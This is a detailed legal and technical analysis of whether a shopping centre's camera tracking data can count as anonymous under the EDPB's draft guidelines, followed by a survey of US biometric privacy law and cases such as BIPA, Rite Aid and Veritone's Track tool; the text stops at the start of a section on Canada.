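The retention schedule allows the shopping centre to keep its counts for five years if they are anonymous. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, so the centre could also publish or sell them. If the counts are not anonymous, the centre will have kept, and perhaps shared, personal data without applying the rules. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over data that were less anonymous than the company had assumed.

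The most recent European test is in the EDPB's draft Guidelines 02/2026. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace Opinion 05/2014, in which the Article 29 Working Party set out three similar criteria. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026 (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, press release, 2026), and no final version had appeared by early December. It may take a while, since the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests took just over two years from draft to adoption. Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026) expects the final version to keep the essence of the anonymisation draft. Organisations that found their data anonymous under the 2014 Opinion don't have to repeat the assessment, though the EDPB recommends checking it from time to time.

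### The three criteria

The EDPB's criteria are No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. They apply to records, and a record is everything in the data that the holder knows relates to the same person. A visitor's eight tracklets under one track number are therefore one record, even if they fill eight rows of a table.

Data meet the No Record Isolation criterion if no combination of values belongs to only one person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the Board's example of a table listing five patients by sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis. The table fails because every combination is different. Freshfields gives the example of an office where many employees work in the finance department and many leave after 8 p.m., but perhaps only one does both.

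According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), data fail the No Linkage test if someone can link a record to one in another dataset that certainly or very likely relates to the same person. In one of the Board's examples, a board game shop deletes its customers' names from its purchase records. Some customers list the games they own on a public website, and anyone who compares the two lists can work out who bought what.

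Data fail the No Inference criterion if someone can use them to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data, and couldn't come from general knowledge. "Visitors queue longer on Saturdays" allows a guess about any Saturday shopper, but the guess would be the same without that shopper's data.

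The EDPB suggests testing whether published figures relate to a person by producing them twice with the same procedure, once from the original records and once with that person's records removed. If an observer can draw the same conclusion about the person from both versions, the conclusion doesn't depend on the person's data. If only the version with their records supports it, the published figures relate to that person.

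A conclusion about a person counts even if it isn't certain, as long as it is reliable enough for someone to treat that person differently because of it. The data fails if a method succeeds against even one person in a large dataset. However, the Board doesn't regard the data as failing if a method gets one employee's salary right but nobody can tell which employee it was.

### Whose abilities count

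An operator can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it asks whether anyone could identify a person in the data with any available method, regardless of who will receive the data. Under the contextual approach, it considers what each party that could get hold of the data knows and can do.

The contextual approach reflects the full legal standard and allows more data to count as anonymous, but an operator that overlooks one party able to identify people will wrongly treat personal data as anonymous. The simplified approach is stricter than the law requires, so a complainant can't prove that data are personal just by showing that the data fail it. The EDPB suggests that operators start with the simplified approach and examine individual parties only if it reveals a possible way to identify people.

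In one of the Board's examples, a research institute holds a table of diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. A patient's relatives could find the patient's row if they knew that the patient had taken part. The institute concludes that such people are extremely unlikely to receive the table, even after a leak, so it leaves them out when assessing whether patients can be identified. The shopping centre can't easily argue the same way about its staff, because their managers know who works where and when and also read the visitor reports.

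### When one criterion fails

Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, so the operator has to analyse them further. If a record is unique, the operator has to check whether anyone could use it to single out a person. PPC Land describes the Board's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing connects a set to a particular cinemagoer, so the data can still be anonymous. If a record can be linked to another dataset, the operator tests the combined data against all three criteria again.

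The survey comparison doesn't help an operator that keeps tracks, because anyone in the building can see where a visitor goes but not what they think of a film. Tills, badge readers and phones also record parts of the route.

### The criteria applied to the shopping centre

The table covers four kinds of data the centre might want to keep after its retention periods end. It assumes the centre divides the building into 20 zones.

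| Output | No Record Isolation | No Linkage | No Inference | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors with times | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |
| Numbered tracks without vectors | Fails for most visitors | Fails where tills or badge readers cover the route | Fails, above all for staff | No |
| Hourly flows between zones | Fails where a cell contains one person | Fails in the same cells | Fails in the same cells | Only if the centre merges or removes small cells |
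| Hourly counts per zone | Passes in opening hours | Passes in opening hours | Passes in opening hours, can fail at night | Yes for opening hours, if subtraction reveals nothing |

Vectors are not anonymous, because software can match them with a photograph or other footage. Even without times and places, a match would show that a person was in the gallery. The EDPB calls this membership inference and gives the example of a dataset from which someone can deduce that Alex belongs to a rowing club. A match reveals much more about a person if the building is an addiction clinic than if it is a shopping centre.

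Removing the vectors leaves numbered tracks that can still be linked to people through other records. At any moment about 830 visitors are inside, or 42 per zone. If a customer pays with a loyalty card in the shoe shop at 14:20, the till record shows that her track is one of about 42. If she pays again in another zone half an hour later, only about two other tracks match both payments. After a third payment, there is only a 10% chance that anyone else's track matches all three.

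Flows are totals and contain no individual records, but the counts can be very small. If each visitor makes four stops, 10,000 visitors make 30,000 moves a day. With 380 possible moves from one zone to another and 12 opening hours, the table has 4,560 cells and an average of 6.6 moves in each. Even if each move were equally likely to fall in any cell, about 40 cells would contain exactly one. If a woman sees her neighbour at the clinic between 10 and 11, and the table shows only one move out of that zone for that hour, she learns where the neighbour went next. Daily flows would average 79 moves per cell and carry much less risk.

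The 240 hourly zone counts average 167 visits each. Counts that large don't help anyone find a person, even while the centre still has the video, because they add nothing to what a guard could learn from the recording.

### How many tracks are unique

With 20 zones and 4 stops, there are 20 × 20 × 20 × 20, or 160,000, possible sequences. If all were equally likely, the chance that none of the other 9,999 visitors took the same route as a given visitor would be

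(1 − 1/160,000)^9,999 ≈ e^(−0.0625) ≈ 0.94

About 94% of tracks would be unique, even without a single time in them.

Real visitors often take the same routes, which lowers the share of unique tracks. If half of them follow one of 100 popular routes, such as car park, supermarket, bakery, car park, each route has about 50 visitors, and none of those visitors has a unique track. When the other 5,000 spread evenly over all possible sequences, 97% of them have unique tracks, or about 48% of all visitors. A building's layout also lowers the share, because people can only walk from one camera to a neighbouring one. If each of the 40 cameras had three neighbours, a track of 8 tracklets could take 40 × 3⁷, or 87,480, routes, and 89% of tracks would be unique if those routes were equally likely.

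Adding arrival times further increases the share of unique tracks. If each track also shows the minute of arrival, and arrivals are spread evenly over the 720 minutes of the day, each of the 50 visitors on a popular route has a 93% chance of being the only one on that route to arrive in that minute. Counting all visitors, about 97% of tracks are then unique. Rounding arrival times to the hour removes most of this effect on the popular routes, where about four people would share each hour.

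Merging zones helps more. With five wings instead of 20 zones, there are only 625 sequences, with an average of 16 visitors each. But a visitor who walks from the clinic to the pharmacy and back three times may still be the only one with that sequence.

### Home, workplace and desk

Some tracks identify people through an obvious pattern. In one of the EDPB's examples, a controller collects precise location data from a mobile app, removes the direct identifiers and arranges the rest into a 24-hour track for each user. Every weekday, one user is in the same residential building from 20:00 to 08:00 and in the same commercial building from 09:00 to 17:00. Anyone can infer the user's home and work addresses and add them to the record, so the data fail the No Inference criterion.

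Ceiling cameras in an office produce the same pattern on a smaller scale. A track that starts at 08:50 and stays at one desk for most of the day belongs to the person who sits there, and the seating plan shows their name. The rest of the track then shows how long their breaks were, who they met and whether they visited the company doctor. In the shopping centre, the track that stays in the shoe shop from opening to closing belongs to the assistant on duty.

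### Blurring faces, hashing and changing numbers

The EDPB's guidelines don't recommend particular techniques. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, digidata criticises this and calls the guidelines "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". An operator therefore has to work out for itself what each technique leaves exposed.

Blurring faces stops most strangers from recognising a visitor, but it leaves clothes, build, gait, time and place in the record. Software can still match people almost as well as before, and colleagues who know an employee's jacket can still recognise her.

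Hashing turns an identifier into a code that is hard to convert back. The same identifier always gives the same code, so the code can be used to track someone just as well as the original. If there are few possible identifiers, an attacker can also find the original by hashing each one and looking for a match. An eight-digit loyalty number has 100 million possible values, which an ordinary computer can hash within minutes. Operators can prevent this by mixing in a secret value, but anyone who holds the secret can still find the match.

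Changing the track numbers at random every night prevents anyone from using them to link Monday's visit with Tuesday's. But each day's route stays whole, and the uniqueness figures above don't depend on track numbers. An office worker's new track leads to the same desk each morning, which links the days again. Vectors that the operator keeps overnight would also link them.

The centre could change the numbers every hour instead, which would cut each visitor's route into short pieces. In the afternoon, with 42 people in a zone, it would be hard to tell which new track continues which old one. But late in the evening a zone may contain only one person, and their tracks would be easy to link because the new one begins where the old one ends at 21:00.

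### Hashed phone identifiers at La Défense

A French case tested hashing in pedestrian counting. The advertising company JCDecaux wanted to estimate how many people crossed the plaza of La Défense, a business district near Paris, and which routes they took. It planned a four-week trial in which six Wi-Fi boxes on its advertising furniture would pick up the MAC addresses of phones within 25 metres. French law required the CNIL's permission for this kind of audience measurement. The CNIL refused permission on 16 July 2015, and the French Council of State (2017) dismissed the company's challenge on 8 February 2017.

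JCDecaux had planned to cut the last half-byte (one hexadecimal digit) off each address, add a string of characters (a salt) and hash the result with a key. Two phones would get the same code only if their addresses were identical except for that last digit, which has 16 possible values. The company argued that the risk of identification was negligible, particularly because the trial was short and it had no interest in who the passers-by were.

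The judges rejected this for two reasons. Salting and hashing might keep outsiders away from the data, but JCDecaux itself could still identify people, link records about the same person and draw conclusions about them. Anonymity was also incompatible with the company's aim of measuring how often each phone came back and how it moved from one billboard to the next. According to Osborne Clarke, the CNIL had classified the method as pseudonymisation.

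French law allowed a shorter notice for data that the controller would anonymise soon after collection, and JCDecaux had planned its notice on that basis. Because its data were not anonymous, the company also owed passers-by the full information.

The court applied a stricter standard than the current one. Under the French law of the time, it treated data as anonymous only if neither the controller nor anyone else could identify the person. Since *EDPS v SRB*, it is enough that the likelihood of identification is insignificant for the party concerned. JCDecaux would probably lose under that standard too, because it would have recognised the same phone at several billboards, much as the advertising company in the EDPB's fingerprint example recognises the same browser.

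Enschede also shortened and hashed its addresses, but it escaped its fine because the Dutch regulator had not proved its case. JCDecaux was asking for permission, so it had to supply the information the CNIL needed. It was also open about wanting people's routes, which the shopping centre's software records too.

### Noise in the vectors

An operator can add random numbers to each vector before storing it. The EDPB warns that it is hard to tell whether such noise is large enough to prevent linkage, and that noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways.

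Adding random noise to stored vectors of 512 numbers barely changes their ranking in a search, because the noise is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. In a rough example, all vectors have length 1, two pictures of the same visitor have a similarity of 0.8, and her picture and a stranger's have a similarity of 0.3. If a random vector of equal length is added to each stored vector, and a guard searches with a clean picture of the visitor, her score drops to about 0.57 and the stranger's to about 0.21. Chance moves each score by only about 0.03.

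To hide the difference, the noise would have to be roughly ten times as long as the vector. The software could then no longer recognise returning visitors either, so the centre would have no reason to keep the vectors. If the system adds fresh noise to each of a visitor's eight vectors, anyone who can tell that the eight belong together can average them, which cuts the noise by almost two thirds.

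### Minimum counts and the night cleaner

Statisticians often suppress small counts. With a minimum cell size of 10, for example, the centre would publish no count below 10. This would stop the small flows described above from exposing anyone directly, but it would also remove about seven in eight cells of the hourly flow table if the moves were spread evenly.

For whole tracks, the same idea means keeping only routes that at least 10 people share, which specialists call *k*-anonymity with *k* = 10. In the earlier example with 100 popular routes, the centre would have to delete nearly all the other tracks, or about half of the total. Shared routes can still reveal personal information. If all 50 people on a route stopped at the clinic, an observer who knows that a colleague took that route learns that she stopped there, even without knowing which track is hers.

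Even with a minimum cell size, someone may be able to identify a person by subtracting one count from another. Suppose the centre sends its security contractor a report showing 12 people in the building between 5 and 6 a.m., and sends the tenants on the lower floors a report showing 11 people there in the same hour. Both counts are above the minimum of 10, but the difference shows that one person was on the top floor. The cleaning company's rota lists one cleaner for that floor, so her manager, if he sees both reports, has a record that she was there. If the reports give counts for each quarter-hour, he can also see when she took her break, because the difference drops to zero.

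The EDPB gives a similar example about salaries. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. Its internal report shows that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them costs €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. Under the contextual approach, the published figure is anonymous except to people who can obtain the internal report. Someone without the rota likewise learns only that an unknown person was upstairs. The centre and the cleaning company both have the rota, so for them the counts relate to an identifiable cleaner.

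If even one cleaner can be identified from the table, the whole table is not anonymous, because the EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. The simplest solution is to leave out the hours when the centre is closed, since visitor statistics don't need them. For opening hours, the centre should use one fixed set of zones that don't overlap, give every recipient the same figures, and apply the minimum to differences between counts as well as to the counts themselves.

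### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person can change a published result. A randomised procedure *A* satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

Differential privacy closely resembles the EDPB's comparison of results with and without one person. A smaller value of its parameter, ε, gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, including a person's data makes any given result at most 2.7 times as likely. A manager who thought it 50% likely that the data included a particular cleaner could become at most 73% sure after seeing a result.

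The usual way to protect counts is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the table's counts in total. If each visitor adds one visit to at most four of the 240 cells, Δ is 4, and at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.7. That is around 3% of the average count of 167, an error tenants would hardly notice. In the cleaner's case, a true figure of 1 might appear as 7 or −4, so subtracting two reports would reveal very little.

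The protection weakens with each successive table because the ε values add up. A cleaner who always works the same shift appears in the same cell every time. Averaged over 250 shifts, the noise in that cell has a standard deviation of only 0.36, so it is easy to distinguish one person from none. Visitors who come once a month are far better protected than employees.

Δ is also hard to keep small. A cleaner who covers all 20 zones in each of 8 hours adds to 160 cells, and noise scaled to her contribution would have a standard deviation of 226, more than the average count. The centre could count each person in only four cells a day, but the software would then have to recognise them all day, which is the tracking the centre wants to avoid. Leaving staff areas and closed hours out of the tables is more practical. Differential privacy protects only the published figures, not the video, vectors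 and tracks used to compute them.

### Legal basis and documentation

Anonymising personal data is itself processing, so the centre needs a legal basis for it. If anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose as the earlier processing, the EDPB presumes that the same basis applies. Adding up the day's tracks to count visitors meets that condition. Turning security footage into statistics to sell to a property investor serves a new purpose, which the centre would have to justify separately.

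The same presumption covers the exception in Article 9. If the vectors are biometric data and the centre has no exception for creating them, producing anonymous totals later doesn't make creating them lawful. The lawyers Fritz and Pfleger (2026) also point out that anonymisation doesn't automatically make unlawful collection lawful. Anonymisation does help a controller that relies on legitimate interests, because the EDPB counts immediate anonymisation and deletion of the originals in the controller's favour when weighing those interests against the interests of the people filmed. If the centre anonymises the tracks but keeps the originals, it hasn't shortened storage.

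The centre should also tell visitors about this step. Its information sheet could add that the centre turns tracks into hourly totals and keeps the totals after deleting the tracks.

The centre also has to document how it anonymised the data and tested the result, and keep that documentation. According to Fritz and Pfleger, it should record the source data, the techniques, the parties considered, the other information those parties might have, the outcome for each criterion, and why the remaining likelihood of identification is insignificant. The documentation should contain no tracks or vectors, because keeping them would undo the deletion.

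### Testing the figures before publication

The centre needs the tracks to compare the tables with and without a particular person, so it has to do this before the tracks expire after 24 hours. The software can compute both versions overnight for someone such as a cleaner, the only assistant in the shoe shop, or a volunteer with a known route. If removing the cleaner changes a cell from 1 to 0, the table exposes her, but a change from 167 to 166 exposes nobody.

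A second program should subtract the published totals from one another and flag any difference below 10. It needs to cover every report the centre sends out, including earlier ones and those for other recipients, because two reports that were each harmless alone exposed the cleaner when compared.

The centre can also ask someone outside the project to try to identify a person from the records. Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) explains that the UK regulator, the ICO, recommends a "motivated intruder" test, which assumes a determined person with access to public resources. The EDPB's draft doesn't contain this test. The tester should also receive the staff rota and the seating plan, since the building's managers have both.

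Data that pass the tests may fail later, as new methods and sources of information appear. digidata objects that the draft does not specify how often to reassess or who is responsible once the data have been passed on. The centre should at least repeat the tests when it splits a zone, shortens the counting interval or adds a recipient, or when a rota leaks. The EDPB notes that such a leak may trigger the duty to report a personal data breach.

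More specific guidance may come from Germany. Slides by Daldrop (2026) describe a group of data protection authorities, led by Berlin's, that is preparing worked cases to publish soon after the EDPB adopts its guidelines. One case covers location data from connected cars, which is more like a visitor's track than any example in the EDPB's draft except the 24-hour tracks of app users.

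## Rules in the United States

The operator of a shopping centre in Chicago would need no legal basis for most of the people-tracking data it stores. The United States has no general federal data protection law, and no federal regulation covers face recognition either, according to Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025). Operators are instead subject to state statutes, a few city ordinances and the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces.

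Whether the older state biometrics statutes apply depends on which part of the body the software measures. The laws in Illinois and Texas cover a system that follows visitors by their faces but probably not one that follows them by build and coat, even though the two may produce the same tracks.

### What the Illinois act covers

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) is the statute that has produced the most lawsuits. It defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The definition excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. The act also protects "biometric information", meaning information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, but not information derived from the excluded items.

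BIPA applies only to private entities. It exempts state and local agencies, their contractors while working for them, and many financial institutions, and it does not cover information captured from patients in a health care setting. Its limits on storing passengers' face templates would therefore apply to a shop inside a city-run station but not to the city.

Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what specific purpose and for how long. It must also obtain a written release, and the law has expressly allowed electronic signatures for this since 2024. A sign at the door might give visitors the required information, but walking past it does not count as a written release. Employers may make the release a condition of employment, so they can obtain it more easily than they could obtain consent in the EU.

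A company that holds identifiers must publish a retention schedule. It must destroy the data when the initial purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first. For tracking, the purpose nearly always ends first. If the centre used face templates to join tracklets, it would no longer need the templates once the visitor had left and the software had finished the daily count. It would need a banned shoplifter's template for longer, but the three-year limit would still apply.

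The company may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them. It may share them only with consent or in a few other cases, such as to comply with a warrant or complete a payment the customer requested.

### Damages per person or per scan

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. The act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater, plus lawyers' fees.

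In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park after it took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass, though she didn't allege that anyone had misused it. The Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue a company for violating their rights under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without showing any further injury. This made large class actions practical because plaintiffs didn't have to prove what each member had lost.

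In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the company argued that an employee who scanned her fingerprint to use its computer system had sued too late, because her claim dated from the first scan. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan or transmission. White Castle estimated that damages for the whole class could exceed $17 billion, but the court said the legislature should deal with excessive awards.

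The legislature amended the act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and that person can recover at most once. The same applies to repeated disclosure to the same recipient.

The amendment did not mention lawsuits already under way, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied it to them on 1 April 2026 in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (Brennan, 2026). One plaintiff, a truck driver, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans, worth up to $7.5 million at $5,000 each. Limited to one recovery, he could get $5,000.

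The plaintiffs argued that treating 1,500 violations as one changes people's rights, and that Illinois law normally applies such changes only to the future. The court replied that the legislature had changed only the remedies section. Illinois courts treat such changes as procedural and apply them to pending cases. *Cothron* had decided when claims arise, not how much a court must award.

The Seventh Circuit's retroactivity ruling was a federal court's prediction of state law. *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026) notes that Illinois courts remain the final authority and could disagree. Several state courts had already disagreed, according to Mondaq's *BIPA amendment precluding per-scan recovery held retroactive*, though no Illinois appellate court had yet ruled. The ruling may also send cases back to state court, because federal courts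 generally hear such suits only if more than $75,000 is at stake for an individual or more than $5 million for a class, and smaller damages can bring a case below those limits.

### What face templates could cost the centre

If the centre stored face templates of one day's 10,000 visitors without a release, it could owe $10 million at $1,000 a person, or $50 million if a court found the violation reckless. If each of the 80,000 tracklets had counted as a separate scan, as plaintiffs argued before the amendment, the figures would be $80 million and $400 million.

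Under the amended act, potential damages depend on how many different people are scanned, so repeat visits do not increase them. If the centre opened 360 days a year and each visitor came 12 times, it would scan 300,000 different people and could owe $300 million at the lower rate. People have five years to sue.

As Duffy and colleagues read it, the cap does not expressly limit recovery for a missing retention policy, profiting from the data or poor security. Sending the templates to the analytics vendor without consent would be a separate violation and could add another $10 million for the same 10,000 people.

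Courts might award less. Brennan notes that damages under the act appear to be discretionary, and the Illinois Supreme Court has said a judge could set an amount that deters violations without destroying the business. But visitors don't have to sue individually. In March 2026, the Seventh Circuit let a single class action proceed for Illinois users of Amazon's virtual try-on feature, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026).

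### Why body vectors may fall outside

The centre's 512 numbers describe build and clothing, which are not on the Illinois act's list of biometric identifiers. The act expressly excludes height and hair colour. The numbers aren't "biometric information" either unless they derive from a listed identifier. The act has no counterpart to the EDPB's reasoning about visitors to a shopping mall, which relies on physical characteristics in general.

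The operator's main legal risk is that a whole-body vector can contain facial information. The exclusion of photographs may not protect the operator, because a federal judge in Chicago held in *Rivera v. Google* (2017) that a face template made from a photograph can be a scan of face geometry.

*Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar dispute about lists of numbers, which is now heading for trial. Apple's Photos app detects faces and upper bodies, crops both and represents each face by 128 numbers. On 30 September 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel found that the network "does not map the coordinates of the face", but she left three questions to be settled on the facts: whether the 128 numbers count as a scan of face geometry, whether someone could use them to identify a person, and whether Apple has control over faceprints that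 never leave a user's own phone or computer. She rejected only the claim about the cropped face pictures. An Illinois operator could therefore probably store cropped images without coming under the act, but a dispute over a vector containing facial information might have to go to trial.

In the same case, Apple argued that it could not control data it was unable to read. According to Rijo, the judge held that end-to-end encryption does not stop Apple from controlling the data it syncs to its own servers, because it can still lock, move or delete that data. A vendor that hosts an encrypted gallery of face templates should expect the same ruling.

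Operators can also argue, much as Bitkom does in Europe, that they cannot identify the people they track. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that the "face signatures" Facebook computed for people without accounts were not biometric identifiers, because Facebook could not identify anyone from them. The centre doesn't know its visitors' names either. However, Facebook discarded those signatures, whereas the centre keeps a gallery to recognise the same person again, and a guard can usually match a track to a face.

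### Hands in cashierless shops

BIPA can apply to a system that does not scan faces, because its list of biometric identifiers includes hand geometry. In September 2023 customers sued Amazon over Just Walk Out, the technology that charges shoppers for what they carry out of a shop. They alleged that it collects, stores, shares and profits from their biometric data, according to *Amazon Hit with Biometric Privacy Class Action Over ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology*. Wood (2024), in *Amazon Can't 'Just Walk Out' On BIPA Claims*, reported that a federal judge let most of the claims against Amazon and the operator of a shop at Midway Airport proceed.

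Amazon denies collecting identifiers. One of its engineers declared that the software tracks what happens to products using the hand's location as an anchor, and isn't designed to identify people by hand geometry. Biometric Update's *Amazon ordered to share ‘limited source code’ in biometric data privacy dispute* argues that the software must connect each product with a particular shopper, or customers would pay for one another's groceries. That is true, but the software could do this by following the whole body and using the hand only to see who reached for the shelf.

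Only the code can show whether Amazon's Just Walk Out system scans hand geometry. In March 2026 the court ordered Amazon to hand over a limited part of the code. In May a magistrate judge decided that Amazon need not provide the development branch. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Won't Have to Turn Over All of Its 'Just Walk Out'* (2026) reports that he considered the branch possibly relevant but disproportionate. Neither order decides the hand geometry question. Storing a point that marks where a hand is would be hard to call a scan, but comparing the shapes of two hands at the same shelf would be much closer to one.

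A cashierless shop could obtain releases more easily than the centre could in its corridors, because the shop's customers often identify themselves with an app at the gate. The app could show the notice and collect a signature. A customer's companions would have to sign too.

### Other states and New York City

| Law | What it covers | Before collection | Deletion | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
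| Texas | Same body parts as Illinois | Notice and consent, not necessarily written | Within a reasonable time, at most one year after the purpose ends | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| Washington, 2017 act | Unique biological characteristics, but not data generated from video | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use | When no longer reasonably necessary | Attorney general |
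| Colorado, rules from July 2025 | Biological, physical or behavioural data that can identify someone uniquely | Notice and consent | When the purpose ends, or 24 months after the last interaction, or soon after a review finds the data unnecessary, whichever is earliest | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California | Physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics used to establish identity, including gait | Notice with retention periods | When no longer reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose | State regulators; individuals only after certain data breaches |
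| New York City | Physiological or biological characteristics, with an open-ended list | Sign at every customer entrance | No rule | Individuals |

In **Texas**, only the attorney general can sue, but the penalties can be large. At $25,000 per violation, 10,000 face templates could cost up to $250 million, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over face recognition on Facebook. The law doesn't cover body vectors, for the same reason as in Illinois.

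**Washington's** 2017 act exempts data generated from video and doesn't treat security, including the prevention of shoplifting, as a commercial purpose, though it otherwise looks broader than those two. The video exemption alone would exclude the centre's tracking. The state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers more. It treats biometric data, including gait patterns that contain identifying information, as consumer health data, and lets individuals sue under the state's consumer protection law. A Seattle shop that recognised customers by their walk would need to check the 2023 act first.

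**Colorado** comes closest to European law. Its definition covers physical and behavioural characteristics and depends on whether data can be processed to identify someone uniquely, so a vector describing someone's build might qualify. Controllers must have a written policy, review at least once a year whether they still need the data, and normally delete data they no longer need within 45 days. Employers can require staff to consent to biometric access control, but they may not obtain consent to keep those data for tracking employees' current location. A centre that tracked its cleaners by face or gait would have trouble complying with that rule.

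**California** doesn't require consent in advance. Its consumer privacy act applies mainly to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $26 million and to those that trade in the data of 100,000 people or households. They must state, at or before collection, how long they intend to keep each category of personal information, or the criteria for deciding. Personal information includes anything that could reasonably be linked to a person, so the centre would probably have to disclose a retention period for its vectors and tracks even if they weren't biometric. Separate entries such as "vectors, 4 hours" and "tracks, 24 hours" would do this, but a single line about "video data" probably wouldn't, because it omits the records that the software makes.

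**New York City** requires shops, restaurants and places of entertainment to post a plain-language sign if they collect biometric identifier information, and bans them from selling that information. The definition includes "any other identifying characteristic". Ordinary video is exempt if no software analyses it to identify people. A customer must give a shop 30 days' written notice to correct a missing sign before suing for $500.

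One customer tested the reach of that definition by alleging that an Amazon Go store he entered in Manhattan in January 2023 identified him by the shape and size of his body, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Amazon Resolves NYC Biometric Lawsuit*. Amazon then apparently put up some signs, which he considered inadequate, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York City biometric law* (2023). In another case, over palm scanners, a judge dismissed most of the claims against Amazon and all of those against Starbucks, and the parties later agreed to dismiss the rest, according to Baker Botts' *Amazon and Starbucks Escape Biometric Privacy Class Action in Federal Court*. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling on body shape, but signs are so cheap that a New York operator has no good reason to wait for a ruling before posting them.

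### Tools sold as tracking without faces

Some vendors use the gap in these laws as a selling point. Veritone, an American video analytics company, offers police and other customers a tool called Track, which finds the same person in different recordings. According to Futurism, Track has 400 customers and matches people by features that include shoes, clothing, body shape, gender, hair and accessories. Veritone promises results "without using biometric data" on its website, according to StateScoop (2024).

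In MIT Technology Review's 2025 report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, described the idea behind the company's Track tool as finding a way to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". The tool also works when a face is hidden. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the magazine that it had not previously seen a non-biometric tracking system in wide use in the United States. It thinks the tool raises privacy concerns similar to those of face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes*.

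Veritone's description of the features Futurism lists is probably correct under the Illinois definition, and a law that restricts only face recognition wouldn't cover them. But Veritone goes further in its marketing, where it claims that Track follows people without any personally identifiable information. Investigators use the tool because a recording of a person's body and clothes, with a place and a time, can lead them to a name. Queen Mary University of London, where the underlying software originated, makes the narrower claim that the product performs no biometric identification "that would reveal a person's identity".

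A track is much less reliable evidence than a good face match once the suspect has changed clothes. A statute about face geometry gives little protection to someone stopped because their jacket resembles the suspect's.

### The Rite Aid order

The federal ban on unfair practices depends on harm to consumers, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act no matter which part of the body a system measures. The FTC's main case on cameras in shops concerns the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the chain built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. Rite Aid didn't test the system's accuracy before using it or tell customers about it.

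The system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. The software sometimes matched a customer with someone whose original incident had happened thousands of miles away. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian communities than in mostly white ones.

The size of the database explains part of this. If the shopping centre compared each of its 10,000 daily visitors once with 1,000 stored pictures, at the false-match rate of one in 10,000 assumed earlier, it would get about 1,000 false matches a day, and Rite Aid's database was much larger.

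The December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. For other biometric surveillance systems, it required the company to notify people when it enrolled them in a database, investigate complaints, and stop using any system whose risks it couldn't control. Rite Aid also had to delete biometric information within five years of collecting it, which is far longer than European regulators would accept for most camera data.

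The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology* describes this as covering derived data and models. If the shopping centre's vendor had trained a matching network on unlawfully used pictures, a similar order would require it to delete the network as well as the gallery.

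The FTC's order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in October 2025, and it concerns faces. However, the FTC's May 2023 policy statement defines biometric information to include images and descriptions of a person's body and characteristic movements such as gait. An American centre that tracked visitors by their build, never measured its error rate and sent guards after the wrong people could face a similar complaint, even in a state with no biometric law.

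## Regulators' decisions in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Brazil

Privacy regulators and courts in five other countries have dealt with cameras that analyse people in malls, shops and stations. Most of these systems measured faces, but some of the reasoning also applies to systems that track people by build and clothing, especially on data held for only a moment and copies held by a vendor.

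### Canada: five million face vectors on an old server

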